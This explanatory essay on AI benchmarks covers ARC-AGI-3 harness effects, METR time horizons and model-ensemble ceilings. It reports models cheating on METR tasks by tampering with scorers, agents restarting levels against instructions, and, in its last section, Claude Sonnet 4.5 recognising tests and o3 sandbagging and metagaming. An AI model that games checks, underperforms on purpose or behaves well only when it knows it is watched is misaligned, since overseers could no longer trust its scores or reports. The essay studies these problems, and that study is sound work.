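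People disagree about what follows from this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, does not claim that Astra has reached it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the system a genuine advance but thought the key question was how robust its abilities are, which nobody knew. ARC Prize and Marcus are right to be cautious, because even a perfect score on 55 games can't establish general intelligence when the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

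ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That is stricter than the test its human testers faced. They had no notepad either, but unlike the model, they could remember their thoughts from earlier moves.

Many reports, including The Next Web's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

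ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust special harnesses, which contain human ingenuity and can help on some games but not others. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

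This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI did not develop its memory features for these games and offers them to every customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made the same distinction in July. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings available to all users. He granted that comparisons become less equal when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

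The Standard harness, too, can suit one company's models better than another's. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning is hurt more when the harness deletes that reasoning. The Decoder read Chollet's reply as a concession that the official test had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage.

The 62.7% score measures how Astra compares with other models on the same minimal interface, while the 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its users have. The higher score is the better estimate of Astra's capability, and the lower one understates it considerably.

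The higher score is weaker evidence of Astra's lead over its rivals, because they might also gain from a better set-up. The Next Web mentions that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia. If that harness contained nothing specific to the games, Opus 5 could already do in July much of what made Astra famous in September.

Neither harness can rule out that a developer trained its model on similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number codes for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned them. ARC Prize reports nothing comparable about Astra, but outsiders can't easily check. *Schema* (2026), which presents a new agent for ARC-AGI-3, used the 25 public games because ARC Prize doesn't release the others for general academic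 use.

Scores on the public games can't be compared directly with official scores. The foundation described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its paper, but as harder in its later testing policy. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol comes from the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.16% comes from the semi-private ones, so these scores don't show that Sol beats Opus 5.

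### Gains from tools, prompts and other set-ups

Researchers measured gains of this kind well before Astra. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better, and picking the best of several answers. To compare them, the paper estimated how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to using more than five times as much, and some to more than twenty times. METR's gain with GPT-4 a year later, from 30% to 38%, was more modest.

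The newer results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that gains are large when the original set-up lacked something the model needed, such as a memory of its own reasoning, and small otherwise. Once Astra had that memory, more reasoning effort could add only about three points, partly because the score was already near its maximum. The Duke harness supplied nothing that helped Opus 4.6 on the game where it scored 0% twice.

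Tools, too, can change what a test measures. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run programs. For the maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code. This is reasonable for a comparison with people, but an employer who wants to know what Astra can do would let it use the tools.

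To find out how much a harness contributes, testers have to keep the model fixed and change only the harness. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) does this on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with four agent designs, two OpenAI models and two levels of reasoning effort. Even then, control isn't complete, because the agents sometimes restarted a level on their own despite instructions not to, and a restart counts as an action and can lower the score. Many papers don't report the set-up in enough detail for readers to separate its effect from the model's.

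### The effect of budget

A model's budget may be money, computing time, or the number of moves or attempts it gets. ARC-AGI-3 stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. If that ends the run on level three of five, the model never gets to try levels four and five, which carry 60% of the weight. The foundation considers the cutoff's effect on scores negligible because a level that takes five times the baseline earns only 4%, but this reasoning covers only the level where the model got stuck.

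ARC Prize's testing policy sets a maximum of $10,000 for a run on the semi-private games, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that. If ARC Prize had enforced this limit strictly, the public might have seen lower scores for Astra, or none.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, which consists of 68 open mathematical problems, is a clearer example. Because the problems are open, there should be no published solutions for a model to memorise. Astra solved two of them (2.9%) under a fixed budget and reportedly five (7.4%) across all attempts.

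The fixed-budget result is the right one for comparing models, provided the others get the same budget. The five solutions are better evidence of what Astra can do, since failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct. But nobody can plan around a success rate of five out of 68 without knowing how many attempts it took and what they cost. A larger budget might also produce a sixth solution.

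### What "missing 82% of performance" means

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Capability Frontier* and ask what many models could achieve together. They claim in the subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The researchers, most of them at the company Martian, ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. They then compared the best single model on each benchmark with an ideal procedure that always uses the right model for each question.

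Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and model B answers only 70, including 10 that A gets wrong. Someone who always knew which model to ask would get 90 right, cutting errors from 20 to 10. Fowler and colleagues calculate their 54% reduction in errors in the same way. The 82% figure also assumes that every model answers each question ten times, and that a perfect judge that costs nothing finds a correct answer if there is one among the 210 answers.

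| Method | Average accuracy | Reported reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | – |
| Ideal model for each question | 88.8% | 54% |
| One answer from each model, perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ten answers from each model, perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% |

The 82% is therefore the reduction in errors, while accuracy rises by only about 13 points. Even as a reduction in errors, 82% is on the high side, because the average error rate falls from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%. Fowler and colleagues get 82% by averaging the reductions on each benchmark, so one easy programming test, where accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, counts as a 100% reduction.

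The researchers do correct carefully for another source of exaggeration. If several models are equally good, the one that scores highest in a few runs was probably lucky, and picking it overstates what it can do. For equally good models they estimate the excess as

excess ≈ σ√(2 ln L / G)

where L is the number of models, G the number of runs, and σ how much a model's results vary from run to run. With 21 models and ten runs the excess is about 0.78σ, and with 50 runs it would be about 0.35σ. In practice the correction was small, and lowered the average accuracy of the ideal choice from 89.4% to 88.8%. The same kind of luck can affect anyone who reports the best of several runs. The Next Web found that OpenAI's draft announcement for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches its result at maximum effort. The 99.9% is the best of the six runs with the Provider Adapter, although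 here the choice makes little difference.

The perfect judge is a much bigger problem. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices. If 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, and the perfect judge would pick that answer. So the 100% score that Fowler and colleagues report with one answer from each model is no evidence that the models know the science. The average cost also rises, from $0.17 with the best single model to $9.34 with ten answers from every model. The researchers acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money, and they expect that a more efficient method could achieve the gains at lower cost.

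Choosing the best model for every question gives a fair upper limit on what a set of models could do with ideal selection, but it is not a fair measure of any one model, and nobody can yet choose perfectly in practice. The gain is most realistic in programming and formal mathematics, where software can check answers, provided the checks are sound. For a medical question or a legal opinion, someone would have to recognise the right answer among 210, and a person who can do that may be able to answer the question without the models.

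## METR's time horizon: measuring near the limit of the test

A percentage score cannot rise above 100%, however capable a model becomes. METR avoids this ceiling by reporting a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. But measuring a long time horizon requires long tasks, and in 2026 METR was running out of them.

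The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study METR's chart of time horizons for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down, and that AI companies compete for the longest time horizon. METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff, gets most of its money from private philanthropies. The major AI companies don't fund it, but they give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing their models.

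### How METR calculates a time horizon

For its original chart, METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, most of them in software (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). The easiest, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take seconds. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes two of the longer ones. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data takes a programmer about eight hours. Repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot, so that it follows a curved path even when its wheels slip, takes about 30 hours.

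METR then runs the AI model on the same tasks. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models too. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the models of early 2025 solved almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. Between these extremes the success rate falls gradually, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to describe the fall:

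success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so METR finds the time horizon where the curve crosses 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to sixteen.

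Epoch AI uses the same kind of formula for its Capabilities Index, but it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans. This gives METR's result a unit anyone can understand, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption that tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. A model with a four-hour horizon may take only minutes to complete, or fail, a task that takes a person four hours.

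### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success. These two values are enough to calculate the slope. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes takes 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.405 per doubling, and the formula gives these success rates:

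| Time a skilled person needs | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 25% |

The curve is very flat. The model should still solve one in three 16-hour tasks, even though they are more than three times as long as its time horizon. This makes the horizon hard to estimate, because models with quite different horizons would get similar results.

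Suppose a second model has the same slope as Opus 4.5 but twice the horizon, 9 hours 38 minutes. It should succeed on 53% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 43% for Opus 4.5. METR's original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. If all 14 took exactly eight hours, Opus 4.5 would solve about six and the second model between seven and eight. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. If both models had a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.405, their success rates would be 29% and 58%, a difference of four tasks, which would be easier to detect.

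The shorter tasks help too, since METR fits one curve to all the results. But they provide little information about where the curve crosses 50% unless success rates actually follow the assumed shape. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was above 20 hours, more than four times the estimate.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The added tasks made the confidence intervals for recent models considerably narrower. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model was the same.

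### Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

The larger set was soon too easy as well. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval extends much further upwards than downwards because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to judge how long tasks must be before the model usually fails.

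His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to something like 8 or 20. The 14-and-a-half-hour figure was already out of date when Lee's article appeared, because METR had corrected the statistical model behind the curve in March 2026. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and the value for Opus 4.6 fell to 12 hours.

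When an ordinary benchmark saturates, the scores make it obvious. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, the best models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is little room left to improve. A saturated time-horizon test may instead produce a result far above the previous record, and only the confidence interval will show that the estimate is unreliable.

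Claude Mythos Preview was beyond the range of the test. In May 2026 METR reported the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. If a model solves three of those five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be from about 15% to 95%. METR could be confident that Mythos Preview was more capable than the previous year's models, but it could not tell by how much.

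METR had expected to need harder tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member predicted that the team might struggle to create software tasks that could measure the best models through the end of 2026. One reason was that AI agents had already written imperfect versions of a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), which would take people weeks or months.

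Timing people on tasks of that length is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

### How cheating changes the estimate

In June 2026 METR published three time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some of the tasks. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer in the test's files or by tampering with the program that scores it. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheated attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

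The range is so wide because the curve is flat and there are few long tasks. On a curve like Opus 4.5's, raising the success rate on long tasks from 45% to 55% would double the time horizon. Going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes fewer than three doublings, so a modest number of disputed attempts could account for the difference.

None of the three is quite the right measure of capability. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which is probably untrue for some tasks. Leaving out the cheated attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, this removes the tasks it was most likely to fail and makes the estimate too high. Counting cheating as success is the hardest to defend, because a program that passes the test only by cheating is useless to someone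 who needs it to work.

Sol's honest capability is therefore probably between 11.3 and 71 hours. METR did not treat any of its June figures as robust, and 71 and 270 hours are far above the 16 hours beyond which it considers its measurements unreliable. Depending on which of the three figures a reader saw, Sol's time horizon could seem slightly shorter than Opus 4.6's or more than twenty times as long.

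### How fast time horizons double

Most people use the chart to judge how fast AI is improving, and METR has published several answers:

| Published | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
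| November 2026 | frontier models, new tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The three estimates from January use the same results and differ only in where the trend line starts. They would be about equal if progress had been steady since 2019, but they get shorter as the starting date gets later, which suggests that progress sped up around 2023 or 2024. METR had mentioned in its original report that the doubling time from 2024 on might be three to five months, but it had only six data points to support this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update.

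Starting the trend later gives a better picture of the current pace, but it leaves fewer models, and the newest of these have the widest intervals. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours six months later, which implies a doubling every three months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be about eight months at the low end and about six weeks at the high end. METR's trend line uses more than two models, so it is less uncertain, but its last few points strongly affect a short trend.

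News reports sometimes confuse the estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original estimate was seven months, and a reader who doesn't know this will miss most of the change since then.

Equal steps on the chart may also require unequal improvements in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although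 both are tenfold increases.

The easy stretch includes most of the distance from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes in March 2023, to OpenAI's o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024. So the chart probably overstates progress in those two years. The easy stretch doesn't explain the faster growth since then, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes. If anything, Fithian's result makes the recent gains more impressive.

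*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had recently started to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward, and they could not keep raising its share of the total for long. The November estimate shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet. Its doubling time is longer than the 89 days measured since 2024 but shorter than the 131 days measured since 2023, and the tasks have changed since those measurements.

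### Common misreadings of the chart

Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people read too much into the results in "a bunch of ways". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes her in his list of misunderstandings about the chart.

A horizon of 16 hours is measured at 50% success, so it doesn't show that a model can do 16 hours of work dependably, though it is commonly misread that way. After the result for Mythos Preview, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low standard and that the chart covers only software tasks. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph, Marcus replied that the same tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success.

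Marcus has a point about the 80% version. It puts Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, and METR has 31 tasks at least twice that long. But METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours supports Wildeford on the 50% version, which most people quote.

If the curve for Opus 4.5 held at high success rates, its time horizon would be just under two minutes at 95% success and about seven seconds at 99%. These numbers should not be taken literally. Three faulty tasks out of 228 would keep even a perfect model below 99%, so METR's tasks cannot establish that any model is 99% reliable.

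Another mistake is to assume that the tasks resemble ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are so contrived that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR, which listed five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

- A program can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements.
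- The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- It rarely has to save a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.
- The surroundings mostly stay the same unless the model changes them.

METR also recognised that its human times come from generally skilled programmers and that a specialist who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. A company considering whether a model can replace an engineer who has worked on the same program for years should therefore expect the engineer to need much less time than METR lists for a task.

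Witkin is right that no one can convert a time horizon directly into jobs, but "almost nothing" goes too far. The best models in 2026 could do the kinds of tasks that every model failed in 2023. That is real progress, even if the tasks are tidier than office work.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results with longer and more varied tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. It also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

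The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of the best models was still doubling about every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had calculated that models would reach week-long tasks some time in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months.

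To include such long tasks, METR had to give up some of what made the original method convincing. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because timing people on all the tasks would have been impractical. If the estimates are twice as long as they should be for every task, every time horizon is too, but the doubling time is still correct. If the estimates are off by a larger factor for longer tasks, the doubling time is also wrong.

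The time horizon rose from 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 40 hours for Astra in September 2026. That is 3.7 doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is close to METR's trend. Suppose METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were right for short tasks, but the supposed 40-hour tasks would really take 20 hours. Astra's time horizon would then be 20 hours, and the doubling time would be almost five months, still shorter than METR's original estimate of seven months.

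An outside analysis tested how sensitive the results are to errors of this kind. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, noted that METR had treated the average time of the successful human attempts as the exact length of a task. This ignores the people who failed, the small number of attempts on each task, and the tasks that nobody completed, for which METR had to use a rough estimate. ErnestScribbler recalculated the results with these uncertainties included:

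| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals become 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Time horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a consistent error as large as the differences between people | Time horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the uncertainty for a single model is much larger. A factor of 2.3 in either direction would put Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting the noise in the model's own results.

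Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the time horizon, because people who give up on a task would usually have needed longer than those who finished. Averaging only the successful times makes the task look shorter than it is, which underestimates the time horizon of a model that solves it.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary skilled person, and time horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. Witkin's complaint that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people is therefore a serious objection to the individual values. It is a weaker objection to the trend, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks. (ErnestScribbler's own results also need checking, since AI wrote practically all of the code.)

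Time horizons can also be estimated from general benchmark scores. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. This is close to METR's estimate of a working week, but the two estimates are not fully independent. Converting an index score to a time horizon relies on how scores and horizons were related in models that METR had already measured, so any error in METR's older figures for how long tasks take people would carry over to the converted estimate.

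### Tasks that need judgement

METR also added tasks that a program cannot score, because AI research involves more than writing code that passes a test. Researchers also choose which questions to pursue and decide whether an argument is any good. How well models make these judgments affects how much they could speed up AI development. METR had examined that potential speedup at Anthropic earlier that month.

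In one task, models designed new AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America, which summarises MIT Technology Review's article on the update, reports that the staff found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models did improve on the design task. METR rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than the standard for actual use, since the staff still found no design they wanted. According to a summary line in Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar, but that doesn't fit the rating the article gives for Opus 5.5.

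It is hard to tell from the design task how far models are behind people, because that depends on how many human proposals the same staff would have rejected. Expert reviewers can be harsh, as METR's software maintainers were with human fixes that their projects had already accepted. The philosophy task is clearer here because METR compared the models with people, but judging arguments is only a small part of research.

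A plausible reason models lag on such tasks is that developers use reinforcement learning most successfully where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. They have no comparable way to reward a good choice of research direction, whose value may not be clear for years. Models may therefore keep improving quickly on METR's original kind of task and more slowly on the rest, which would make a chart of the original tasks a less and less useful measure of how well models can do AI research as a whole.

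OpenAI reported a similar difference two days before METR's update. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the difference is more than thirtyfold at 80% success, though people disagree about how to interpret it.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

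METR has too few judgement tasks to measure a trend. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Longer programming tasks mainly cost more money, but for judgement tasks METR also needs people who can recognise good work and agree about it.

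## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3: models that can tell they are being tested

An examiner who watches Ana drive for forty minutes assumes that she will drive much the same way when nobody is sitting beside her. Every test needs an assumption like this, because testers want to use the result to predict what happens elsewhere. Unlike a car in a crash test, Ana knows she is being tested, so she can break the assumption. She may keep to the speed limit because the examiner is watching, or stall the engine on purpose to fail if she no longer wants the delivery job.

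Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, mostly distorts tests of behaviour, which check whether a model will lie, help a criminal or sabotage its employer. A model that recognises such a test can behave well until the test is over. Awareness affects capability scores much less, because knowing that a mathematics problem comes from an exam doesn't give the model the answer. Sandbagging, or deliberately getting questions wrong, does distort capability scores by making a model look weaker than it is. In September 2025, Anthropic published evidence of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study that found both evaluation awareness and sandbagging in models including o3.

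### How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, relies heavily on automated audits. In each audit, a second Claude model received one of about 400 short scenario descriptions. It then played the user, made up emails and tool outputs, and tried to provoke bad behaviour, typically over 60 messages or more. A third Claude model judged the transcript.

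In one audit, the simulated user voiced a strong political opinion, then switched to the opposite one when Sonnet 4.5 brought up nuance. The third time this happened, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that people don't change their minds this way and that it thought the user was testing it. Anthropic found remarks or refusals of this kind in about 13% of audits. To make the scenarios more believable, Anthropic had a separate model reject obviously unrealistic messages before Sonnet 4.5 saw them. This lowered the awareness scores by about 25% and raised misaligned behaviour (the kind its developers did not want) by about 5%.

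The rate depends heavily on the test. Before release, Anthropic also gave the model to Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated audits | about 13% | – |
| AISI's scenarios | 16.6% | Sonnet 4: 3.5%; Opus 4.1: 1.6% |
| Apollo Research's scenarios | 58% | Opus 4.1: 22% |
| Anthropic's scenarios about financial crime | 10% | – |
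| Anthropic's "honeypots", which tempt a model to misbehave | over 80% | – |
| Anthropic's scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | – |

AISI also asked the models directly whether a situation was a test or real use, and Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. So it was probably no better at spotting tests, only more likely to mention them.

In about 52,000 runs of scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, sabotage or fraud, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice, while earlier Claude models had misbehaved consistently. Anthropic had to find out how much of this improvement came from the model recognising that it was being tested.

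### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the recognition

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to an idea. For example, Anthropic recorded the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", and subtracted one from the other. It then removed some of the resulting pattern while the model worked:

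v = a(fictional) − a(real)

a′ = a − k · v

Here a is the activations, v is the pattern, k is the strength of the change and a′ is the altered activations. Anthropic tried suppressing 14 patterns related to fiction, fakery or testing, some of which had become more active during the model's training. As a control, it also suppressed ten random patterns.

| Test | Misaligned actions, normal Sonnet 4.5 | With recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
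|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern | about 11% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 0% | 0% | – |

In one honeypot, the model worked for a company and could delete incriminating files. It normally refused, but when researchers suppressed one pattern, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Suppressing random patterns produced no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect.

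On the honeypots, suppressing test awareness reversed up to nine of the eleven percentage points by which Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Sonnet 4. On research sabotage, it reversed only a few points out of more than forty. These results support Anthropic's conclusion that awareness explains part of the improvement but not all of it, though they don't show exactly how much. They may overstate the effect of awareness, because nine percent is the highest of 14 results and Anthropic had adjusted the strength of the suppression to get large effects, which may also have impaired the model's reasoning. They would understate it if the model had other ways of recognising a test that the 14 patterns didn't capture.

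Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, reaches a similar view with a different argument. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5* he points out that the model also improved in tests it could not tell apart from ordinary use. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone. It guesses that recognising a test may simply bring ethical principles to the model's attention.

### How o3 underperformed on purpose

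OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research that tested for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. One test checked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had to answer questions that measured its ability, but it learned that a high score would have an unwelcome result, such as having its skills removed and not being released.

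OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), reports that o3 sandbagged more often after safety training. The released version sandbagged in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% for a version from before that training.

If a model that can answer 80% of the questions deliberately failed everything in 10.8% of its runs, its average score would fall to about 71%. Some harnesses change scores by more than that, and testers who kept each model's best runs would hardly notice the drop. A model that sandbagged every time would be much harder to catch, because testers would have no good runs to compare with the bad ones.

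It isn't clear why o3 did this. It could have taken the description of the consequences as a hint that it was supposed to fail. OpenAI reports that the behaviour persisted across many variations of the test and seemed at least partly motivated by the consequences for o3's release or abilities. But the company also says that o3's written reasoning often doesn't explain why it misbehaved.

### The rise from 2% to 20.6%

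To find out where o3's talk of testing came from, OpenAI examined versions of the model saved during training. One reinforcement learning run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety exercises. At the start of that run, the model wrote in 2% of behaviour tests that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). By the end, that share had risen to 20.6%. On capability tests, it stayed at zero.

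A broader habit, which OpenAI calls metagaming, grew on both kinds of test. Metagaming is any reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story. On one programming task, the model wondered whether hidden tests would check its work. Such reasoning helps a model satisfy the grader that rewards it during training, so it is unsurprising that training encourages it. On one test, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model thinking more.

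Awareness of being tested also makes the main result of the 2025 study harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo had trained o3 to follow written rules against deception, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the training also made o3 mention testing more often. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. In a separate test built to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly, but one would expect a smaller improvement in more realistic conversations if awareness of being tested had inflated the first result.

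### Newer models and outside testers

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model spoke of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

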